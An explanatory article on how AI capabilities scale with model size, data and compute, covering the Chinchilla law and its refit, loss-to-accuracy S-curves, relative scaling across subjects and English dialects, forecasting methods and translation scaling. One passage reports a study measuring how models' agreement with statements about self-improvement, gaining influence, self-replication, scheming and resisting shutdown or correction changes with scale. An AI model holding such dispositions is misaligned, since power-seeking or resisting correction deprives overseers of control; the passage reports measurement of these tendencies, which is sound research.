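# Why AI capabilities improve at different rates with model size and data, and how long they take to pass from baseline to superhuman

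## What it means for a capability to respond to scale

AI models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data, but their abilities improve at different rates. Some improve steadily as models grow, and some improve slowly. A few stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes and then improve within a narrow one. Researchers describe these patterns with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They give a model's error or score as a function of its size, its data or the computing used to train it. Many forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, are based on these formulas.

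### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. During training, the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The usual measure of data quantity is the number of training tokens, D. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × N × D. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

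Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reversing the sign, and averaging over a large body of text. A loss of 2.58 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 13 on (geometric) average, and a loss of 1.69 means better than 1 in 6.

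### The basic scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with one formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) traces this additive form to Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019). E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set how large each penalty is, and the scaling exponents α and β set how quickly it shrinks.

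With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the floor is 1.69 and

reducible loss = 406.4·N^(−0.34) + 410.7·D^(−0.28)

With 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the parameter term of the loss is about 0.35 and the data term is about 0.54. Using ten times the parameters cuts the parameter term to 0.16, while using ten times the data cuts the data term to 0.28. The extra data reduces the loss more, even though data has the smaller exponent, because the data term started larger.

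Because both exponents are small, halving the size term takes nearly 8 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times the tokens. When one input grows and the other is not the bottleneck, the loss above the floor falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope equal to the negative exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, so the law describes data from a given regime and is not a universal theorem.

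Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The published formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.30 for Gopher and about 0.25 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for the compute optimum, the split of a fixed amount of compute between model size and data that gives the lowest loss on general text. The best split for a single skill can differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately go far beyond that ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

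The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. With the corrected constants, both terms in the example above are initially about 0.36, and a tenfold increase in either input lowers its term to about 0.15 or 0.16, so the advantage of data over parameters nearly vanishes. The original constants also implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used.

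Even when fitted well, the Hoffmann formula is an approximation, because it treats the benefit of extra data as the same for small and large models. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit depends on model size. On runs outside the fitted range, including a model of 25 billion parameters, a formula that allows for this dependence had an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Hoffmann formula. An error of 2.68% is large relative to the differences in loss between one generation of models and the next. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Hoffmann formula predicts worse the further it extrapolates in compute.

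### From loss to accuracy

Most people care about whether a model answers questions correctly rather than about loss itself, and accuracy does not improve linearly as loss falls.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the prediction into two steps. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured each model's task loss on eight multiple-choice tests. Task loss here means how improbable the model finds the correct answer, in bits per byte of answer text. In the first step they fitted the Hoffmann formula to each test separately. In the second they fitted a curve from task loss to accuracy:

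accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is there. The constant b is the accuracy at very low loss, which is close to 100%. The constant a is negative, so accuracy falls towards the level of guessing as loss grows. As loss falls, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

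The score follows an S-shape because the model answers each question with the option it finds most probable. Its probability for the right option can rise for a long time without changing the score, which moves only when the right option overtakes the best wrong one. Few answers become correct while the model is weak, many do in the middle, and towards the end only the hardest questions are left. The middle of the curve can be very steep. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical sense, Bhagia and colleagues also computed a loss that takes the wrong option into account. Accuracy rose from chance to 83% as that loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

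The two-step method predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 2 points on four of the eight tests, and its average error across all eight was about 4 points. That is good for a prediction from small models that used 1% of the compute, but it is a favourable case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data on such predictions and found a close fit to a linear scaling trend only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), loss predicted accuracy along an S-curve at least moderately well for 15 of 24 psychological experiments, after the researchers had tuned the tasks to make that likely. According to the review of earlier work in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026),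 loss on the training text corresponds to capability only as long as the training data stay the same.

### Five meanings of "improves faster"

When someone reports that a model improves faster at one task than at another, the statement can mean any of five things.

- The task has a larger exponent. Each tenfold increase in parameters or data then removes a larger share of the reducible loss. Researchers can compare exponents on the same set of models, and the difference is called the relative scaling slope.
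- The task has a better starting point, meaning a smaller coefficient A or B. Its loss is lower at every scale, though it shrinks at the same proportional rate.
- The task has a lower floor, so improvement can go further before it runs out.
- Accuracy leaves the level of guessing at a smaller scale. This earlier threshold depends on where the S-curve sits as well as on the loss.
- The crossing time is shorter: fewer months or years pass between one stated level and another. This depends on how quickly developers add scale and improve their methods, which no exponent contains.

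Two of the tests that Bhagia and colleagues fitted show how these meanings can differ. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions, both with four answer options. The fits for the two tests have the same data exponent but different coefficients. The values below are calculated from the fitted formulas for a model with 1 billion parameters. The published constants are rounded, so the accuracies could be off by a few points.

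| | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Data exponent | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Data coefficient | 60.37 | 137.35 |
| Data term at 20 billion tokens | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Data term at 200 billion tokens | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy at 20 billion tokens | 55% | 31% |
| Accuracy at 200 billion tokens | 68% | 36% |
| Floor of the task loss | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Accuracy if loss reached the floor | 97% | 51% |

Whether HellaSwag or OpenBookQA responds faster to data depends on the measure. Their exponents are the same, so ten times the tokens removes 45% of the data term on both. OpenBookQA has the larger absolute fall in loss, at 0.13 bits per byte compared with 0.06 for HellaSwag. But HellaSwag improves faster in accuracy, because it is on the steep part of its S-curve while OpenBookQA is still near the bottom of its own.

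The different starting points amount to a fixed lag. OpenBookQA needs about 24 times as many tokens as HellaSwag to bring its data term down to any given value, and this factor is constant because the two exponents are equal. If developers tripled their training data every year, OpenBookQA would lag by just under three years, and if they increased it tenfold every year, the lag would be about 17 months. The floors differ too, and OpenBookQA's fitted floor would limit accuracy to about 51%. That ceiling is specific to one training recipe and one way of posing the questions, so it doesn't show a limit on what language models can do. The accuracy figures are also noisy, because OpenBookQA has only 500 questions.

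When a task's score is still at chance, the loss can show whether the task responds to scale. Bhagia and colleagues also gave models the MMLU questions in the usual exam format, where the model picks a lettered option. In that format, models below several billion parameters do no better than guessing. The 7-billion-parameter model was at chance early in its training, and its score rose sharply around step 70,000 of 928,000. Yet the loss on the correct MMLU answers fell throughout the range of small models, from about 1.43 bits per byte for the smallest to about 0.94 for the largest, according to the fitted formula. MMLU's exponents, 0.23 for size and 0.24 for data, are close to HellaSwag's. Its threshold comes late, however, so the small models' letter scores alone would suggest that it does not respond to scale.

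A falling loss need not lead to a rising score. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes two model families in which loss on MMLU improved about 48 times as much as accuracy, in relative terms. This can happen when a model assigns more probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, leaving the ranking of the options unchanged. A falling loss on a task at chance is evidence that something is changing, but on its own it cannot be used to predict when the model will reach the threshold.

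### Baseline, human level and superhuman

Crossing times need end points, and the usual names for them are vaguer than they sound.

The baseline is the score that guessing or a trivial rule would get. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options, but it is sometimes the wrong comparison. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* points out that a model can often predict people's survey answers with high accuracy by always naming the dominant opinion. If 80% of respondents agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement scores 80% without learning anything about individuals, so whoever reports a baseline has to say which rule produced it.

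Human level is the score at a chosen point in the range of a particular group of people, tested under stated conditions. Proposals differ on all of these. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It treats the median and the 99th percentile of that sample as separate bars. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the upper ones defined by comparison with skilled adults. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, "competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Most adults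 cannot translate between a given pair of languages, so a translation system could easily pass the median of all adults and still fall below the median of professional translators.

Superhuman, on the same ladder, means better than every human. This is the clearest of the three definitions but the hardest to check, because nobody tests everyone. Burnell and colleagues note that it is difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a sample's maximum, and the best performer in a larger sample will tend to be better. In practice, writers often call a model superhuman once it beats the average of some expert group, which is a much lower standard. For GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 70% for experts in the relevant field and 85–88% for leading models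 of the time. Those models had passed the average expert, but these figures don't show whether they had passed the best one.

The human scores used for comparison are often poorly measured or reported. Wei et al. (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 studies that measured people on tests built for AI models and found shortcomings in their methods. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 gave any human comparison, and just one of those stated how much time the people had.

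## Comparing how fast different tasks improve

To compare how fast models improve at two tasks, researchers need to test the same models on both. Otherwise a difference in training could look like a difference between the tasks. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models to make such comparisons and measured how the gaps in performance between tests changed as training compute grew.

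### The relative scaling law

Held and colleagues start from a simpler formula than Hoffmann's, with a single input and no floor:

E(F) = α·F^(−β)

E is the loss on a test and F is the scale, here training compute. The constant α sets the starting level and β is the scaling exponent. (In the Hoffmann formula, α and β are both exponents.) Dividing the loss on one test by the loss on a baseline test gives the relative scaling law:

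G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the ratio of the two starting levels. Δβ, the relative scaling slope, is the baseline's exponent minus the other test's exponent. The other test improves faster than the baseline if Δβ is negative and more slowly if it is positive. If Δβ is zero, the ratio of the losses is the same at every scale.

The researchers trained models of several sizes at each of seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Within each budget, they gave larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute equal, and used the best split between model size and tokens for the scaling law. They repeated this with three collections of text, training 85 models on each: CommonPile (openly licensed and public-domain material), DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages plus machine-written rephrasings). Chinchilla used nearly 6,000 times as much compute as the largest of these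 budgets.

The Nemotron models' results on MMLU show how the calculation works. Held and colleagues grouped the exam's subjects into science and mathematics (STEM), humanities, social sciences, and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. They give these losses for the first two groups, from which the ratios and exponents follow:

| | STEM | Humanities | Humanities ÷ STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
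| Loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.45 | 3.16 | 1.29 |
| Loss at 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Exponent | 0.098 | 0.146 | Δβ = −0.048 |

Compute grew by two factors of ten, so the STEM exponent is log₁₀(2.45/1.56)/2, or 0.098. The same calculation gives 0.146 for the humanities. A Δβ of −0.048 means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss by about 0.9.

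At the start, the humanities needed about 5.7 times as much compute to reach the loss that STEM already had, but by 10²⁰ FLOP they needed only about 1.2 times as much. The lag between two tasks changes with scale when their exponents differ. HellaSwag and OpenBookQA had equal data exponents, so the lag between them was a constant factor.

One of the formula's two weaknesses is that it does not level off when the two tests reach parity. Extrapolating from the numbers above, the humanities loss equals the STEM loss at about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and is 17% below it at 10²² FLOP. Nothing in the experiment supports the 17% figure, so "convergence" describes only the range the researchers measured.

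The other weakness is that the fit has no floor. Suppose the reducible loss on two tests falls from 2 to 1 over a hundredfold increase in compute, but one test has a floor of 0 and the other a floor of 1. Total loss then falls from 2 to 1 on the first test and from 3 to 2 on the second, giving apparent exponents of 0.15 and 0.09. This difference of 0.06 is larger than the one between STEM and the humanities, even though reducible loss shrinks at the same rate on both tests. A difference in relative slopes can therefore reflect a difference in floors, and the 255 models cover too narrow a range of compute to rule this out.

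### Subjects, dialects and risk behaviours

The other academic subjects at least partly caught up with STEM on all three collections of text. The table shows how far each group's performance was behind STEM at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → parity |
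| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → parity | 8% → parity |

The humanities gap started at the same size for models trained on DCLM and models trained on Nemotron, but it shrank by less than half with DCLM and by about four fifths with Nemotron. The questions and the model design were the same, so the exponent depends partly on data composition.

English dialects improved at different rates as compute grew. Held and colleagues compared loss on ten national varieties with loss on American English, using written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples about a million words per country. Loss fell for every variety, but not every gap with American English shrank. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on American English, while Singaporean English's gap stayed about the same. Sri Lankan English lost 0.5 to 0.9 points and Nigerian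 English lost 0.3 to 0.8. In the CommonPile models, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10²⁰ FLOP, Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5%.

Across the ten varieties, the correlation between a variety's slope and its country's English-speaking internet population when the texts were collected was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on which of the three collections of text was used for training. The size of the initial gap had no clear relation to that population. This suggests that more text from a group raises the rate of improvement more than the starting point. But this is a correlation over ten countries, and the three collections are not independent tests because the countries are the same each time.

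The researchers also varied model size and data separately. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of tokens fixed shifted the gaps between dialects much as in the main experiment. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens improved every dialect in parallel and left the gaps almost constant, so the differences in rate came from model size. It is unknown whether this holds for models of useful size, since a model this small may lack the capacity to learn the rarer dialects.

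The third comparison used 154 sets of questions, written by language models at Anthropic, that ask whether a model agrees with statements associated with AI risk. The researchers measured the average probability that a model assigns to the risky answer, so a rise is not an improvement. Agreement rose with compute for statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. It stayed flat or fell for scheming and incorrigibility (resisting shutdown or correction). It fell fastest for incorrigibility in the Nemotron models, by 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

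This split is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. All the average probabilities lay between about 49% and 53%, which is close to chance, and agreeing with a statement about seeking power is very different from seeking it. Held and colleagues conclude that adversarial tendencies do not appear to emerge from pretraining, the initial training on general text, but their data support this only for small models with no further training.

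### How the test format affects the measured rate

The format of a test's questions can change how performance on a task appears to vary with scale. Held and colleagues tried three formats for the same MMLU questions.

| Format | Variation in loss explained by compute | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Show the options, score only the letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Hide the options, score the text of each answer | 68% | 57.7% |
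| Show the options, score letter and text together | 61% | 81.3% |

The letter format works well for strong models. A weak model may find the right answer probable without having learned to connect it with the letter for that option, so its loss on the letter is a poor measure of what it knows. Hiding the options avoids this problem, but the model may then word a correct answer differently from the test. A model asked for the most common gas in the atmosphere may put much of its probability on "N₂" and lose credit when the test scores only "nitrogen". Showing the options and scoring the full text of the answer keeps most of the advantages of both formats.

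When models answer multiple-choice questions by letter, part of their measured improvement comes from learning to take multiple-choice exams. Two tasks tested in different formats can improve at different measured rates for this reason alone.

Some tests remain hard to fit even with a smoother measure. When an existing set of models was checked on nine tests, compute explained 77% to 92% of the variation in loss on eight, but only 49% on WinoGrande, which asks which noun a pronoun refers to.

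### How many tasks improve predictably

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study (39%) scaled predictably. The other 28 fell into five groups. Larger models did worse in the first group. Performance rose and fell in the second, was too noisy to fit a curve in the third, and showed no trend in the fourth. In the fifth, it stayed flat and then rose quickly, a pattern that can depend on the choice of metric.

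A task passed if its accuracy closely fit a simple exponential function of the loss on general text. A task whose accuracy followed a clean S-curve failed, because Lourie and colleagues count such curves as hard to extrapolate. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that are predictable with this one formula, and the share that improves with scale could be much higher.

Their comparisons between studies are stronger evidence against the idea that each task has its own fixed rate. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both tested, three followed different trends in the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, because the second study's models covered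 too narrow a range of loss.

The comparison also depends on the text used to measure general loss. Models trained on two different web collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve of HellaSwag performance against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

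Bhagia and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the loss on each test's own answers and by allowing an S-curve, but their prediction errors still differ widely between tests. For the 13-billion-parameter model, predicted accuracy was off by 0.7% of the true value on MMLU and 1.1% on PIQA, but by 17.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions.

One proposed check, which takes little compute, is to measure in advance how much a test's loss fluctuates between the last ten saved versions of a small model. Across ten tests, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. That correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.33.

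A task that is hard to predict from one measure may be easier to predict from another. For the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the loss on ARC-Challenge answers with the loss on general web text cut the prediction error from 16.9% to 1.4%. The same replacement raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. Forecasters don't know beforehand which predictor will work best for a given test.

### Newer methods of prediction

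The 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments* traces some of the irregularity to how researchers train and test small models, which it reports are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. The problem shrinks as models get larger. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

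Poor tuning can distort an exponent. If a study tunes its small models badly but its large ones well, the small models' losses are too high and the fitted improvement is too steep. Comparing two tasks on the same models should remove some of this error, because bad settings hurt performance on both, though perhaps not equally.

Long extrapolations can be unreliable even with good tuning. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but their floors varied widely. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two model designs that differ in where they rescale the signals between layers. One design scaled better within the measured range, but which design was predicted to do better beyond it depended on whether the researchers assumed that both had the same floor. Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness, and it is harder to justify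 assuming a common floor for different tasks.

When small models score zero, there is no trend in accuracy to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by making the test easier. They show the model the start of a worked solution, show it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence its choice of each word. They then fit one S-curve to accuracy as a function of scale and the amount of help, and use it to predict accuracy without help.

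They tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with models from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without help, accuracy stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and help from the stronger model, the method predicted the largest model's accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points, and still off by 12 after adding models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

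A forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute is a strong result, but the method needs correct solutions and assumes that help and scale trade off the same way for large models as for small ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues found this assumption more reasonable for some combinations of models and hints than for others.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also uses worked solutions. The model reads an expert's solution instead of solving the problem itself, and the researchers record how well it predicts each next token. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 possible predictors, and choose one for each test using early training data.

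They forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps, an extrapolation to about 18 times the compute. For comparison, they made the same forecasts from loss on web text and from compute alone. The compute forecast follows Owen (2024), who fitted S-curves to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points.

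| Test | Expert-solution measure | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measure more than halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure works best everywhere. The experiment followed one model through training, so it tested the effect of more tokens but not of model size.

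Using models that other people have already trained avoids the cost of training large ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which infer an underlying scale of capability from the published benchmark scores of many models. A task's rate of improvement is the slope of its score along that scale. The models differ in data and methods as well as in size, so the slope cannot be attributed to any one of these. The approach also needs a broad set of models that already score above chance.

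How well loss predicts performance across model families depends on the text it is measured on. Held and colleagues used their own models to fit a curve from loss on MMLU answers to MMLU accuracy, and the curve also predicted accuracy for three outside families, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text, and the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with performance on six hard reasoning tests. Their own measures reached 0.81. Both studies suggest that forecasts for a task should use loss measured on text close to that task.

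### A historical test, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Real forecasts can be tested on the models from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came in several sizes, so an S-curve could be fitted to its scores on each benchmark and extended to larger models. Google's PaLM (2022) added more data points. The curves measured scale by predicted loss, and scores were adjusted so that 0% was chance and 100% was an estimate of the best possible result.

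GPT-4 (2023) had published scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks:

- On ARC-Challenge, it was ahead of its curve.
- On HellaSwag, it was about where the curve predicted.
- On WinoGrande, and on DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, it was behind.

GPT-4's average was almost exactly on trend. That could count as slightly disappointing, since it also benefited from better training methods and fine-tuning (further training after the initial run), which the curves did not include.

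Forecasts of the average were more accurate than forecasts of individual tests because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for four tests each miss by about 8 points, and the misses are independent, the forecast of their average typically misses by about 4. With twenty tests, it typically misses by less than 2. A forecast of average performance can therefore be useful even when a forecast for translation or physics alone is not.

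Errors that all the tests share do not cancel out, and an error in the compute figure is one of them. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, so its place on the curves was based on an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Google's PaLM 2, plausible values of effective compute ran from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its average score was close to the trend at both ends of that range. Comparing scores with the trend therefore cannot confirm a rate of improvement very precisely, since it did not detect a 3.6-fold difference in compute.

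The forecasts also depended on the scaling law for loss. The original version used a 2020 law that favoured large models trained on relatively little data. Replacing it with the Hoffmann formula led to forecasts of faster progress from the same benchmark scores, because under the newer law, reaching a given loss takes less compute.

The four GPT-4 benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which limited how far the model could exceed its curves. Scores were harder to predict on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, where the smaller GPT-3 models barely improved and the largest improved quickly. The smaller models' scores gave almost no slope to extrapolate.

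## How translation improves with model size and data

Researchers measured how machine translation scales early and in detail, using models that only translate. Developers train such a model on sentence pairs, each a sentence in the source language and its translation in the target language. The model's encoder converts the source sentence into arrays of numbers, and its decoder uses these to write the translation one token at a time.

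### Where to add parameters

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate between English and German on 2.2 billion sentence pairs, enough to keep data from being the bottleneck. Their standard model had six layers in each part. They varied the encoder from 2 to 64 layers with the decoder fixed, did the same for the decoder, and then varied both together. Models with the same total number of parameters had different losses depending on which part the parameters were in, so a law in N alone did not fit. This one did:

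loss = E + α·(126M/N_enc)^(p_enc)·(151M/N_dec)^(p_dec)

N_enc and N_dec are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, which are 126 million and 151 million in the standard model. E is the loss floor, α is the standard model's reducible loss, and the encoder and decoder each have their own exponent. The researchers fitted these four values separately for each test set.

This formula multiplies its two factors, whereas the Hoffmann formula adds its two penalties. Doubling the decoder therefore removes the same share of the reducible loss whatever the size of the encoder. The formula also implies that a huge encoder could make up for a tiny decoder, which is hard to believe far outside the measured range. But when fitted only to models in which either the encoder or the decoder had changed size, it explained 99.8% of the variation in loss among models in which both had changed, including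 some larger than any used for the fit.

The decoder's exponent was larger than the encoder's on every test set, so extra parameters reduce loss more when they go into the decoder. For a fixed total number of parameters, the best share for the decoder is p_dec/(p_enc + p_dec). With made-up exponents of 0.2 for the encoder and 0.3 for the decoder, that would be 60%. The exact split matters little, since only lopsided models did much worse than the best possible. Giving both parts the same number of layers puts about 55% of the parameters in the decoder, and the resulting loss was barely distinguishable from the best.

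This advice goes against common practice. Many developers build models with deep encoders and shallow decoders because they translate faster. The advice also applies only to loss. The usual automatic score for translations is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. It is the geometric mean of four shares, which are the proportions of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. At equal loss, models with enlarged encoders had higher BLEU scores than models with enlarged decoders. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the models themselves or from the search procedure that picks each translation, which they had tuned only for the standard model.

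### Original text and translated text

In a source-original translation test, the source sentences are natural text and professional translators produced the target sentences. In a target-original test, the reverse is true. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than text that people write from scratch, so the target sentences in source-original tests are easier for the decoder to predict.

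The same models improved at very different rates on the two kinds of test. To bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on every source-original test, Ghorbani and colleagues had to make the standard model 2.5 times as large, with about 0.7 billion parameters. They estimated that the target-original tests would require a model 11 times as large as the standard one, with about 3 billion parameters. The source-original tests generally had larger exponents, so performance on them improved faster with model size, but larger models soon had nothing left to gain. Earlier work on general language models had found that changing the test set altered only the multiplier in the scaling law.

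The relation between loss and translation quality also depended on the test text. On target-original text, BLEU rose steadily as loss fell, and the relation followed a power law for the better models. On source-original text, larger models kept reaching lower losses, but their BLEU scores got worse beyond a few hundred million parameters. BLEURT, a score computed by a trained model, showed the same pattern. The large models scored below the mid-sized ones throughout training, so training them for too long was not the cause.

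### More data, noisier data and machine-made data

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, held model size fixed and varied the training data from 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. Their law is

loss = α·(1/D + C)^p

where D is in millions of pairs and C depends on the model's capacity. When data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than C, and the loss falls as D^(−p). When data are plentiful, the loss approaches α·C^p, and only a larger model can lower it much further. The change comes at around D = 1/C, which is about 18 million pairs for their encoder-decoder model of roughly 300 million parameters.

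They then varied the model design and data quality, and fitted one exponent to each group of experiments. The effects in the last column follow from their published coefficients.

| Experiment | Data exponent p | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three model designs | 0.285 | A model with an older type of decoder (an LSTM) needed about 8% more data than the standard design |
| Web text, filtered and unfiltered | 0.278 | Unfiltered text needed about 1.8 times as many pairs as the best filtered text |
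| Random errors added to clean text | 0.296 | The lowest reachable loss rose from 0.87 to 1.00 with errors in the source, and to 1.98 with errors in the target |
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 0.271 | The lowest reachable loss was 0.53 |
| Back-translated pairs | 0.198 | The lowest reachable loss was 1.16 or more |

The researchers estimated that exponents vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the first three are indistinguishable from each other and from the one for ordinary pairs. While data are the bottleneck, a model with a weaker design or dirtier web text needs more data by a constant factor to reach the same loss. With enough data, the filtered and unfiltered web text led to the same loss. This was not true of the artificial errors, which were severe and included random characters, deleted words and mismatched sentences. In the target, these errors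 more than doubled the lowest reachable loss.

Back-translation is the exception. Developers take natural text in the target language and have another model translate it into the source language, which produces the source side cheaply. While data are scarce, a tenfold increase in ordinary pairs removes about 46% of the loss, but a tenfold increase in back-translated pairs removes only about 37%. A likely reason is that random errors differ from sentence to sentence and can average out, while a translation model repeats its mistakes. A model trained on no text about animals, for example, will mistranslate such text systematically. Using a larger model for the back-translation improved α and C but did not change the exponent.

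Ghorbani and colleagues had seen a related limit when they varied model size. With back-translated training data, test loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and then got worse. The model that generated the data had 380 million parameters. They suspected that making a model larger than the one that generated its training text doesn't help, but they didn't test this with a generator of another size.

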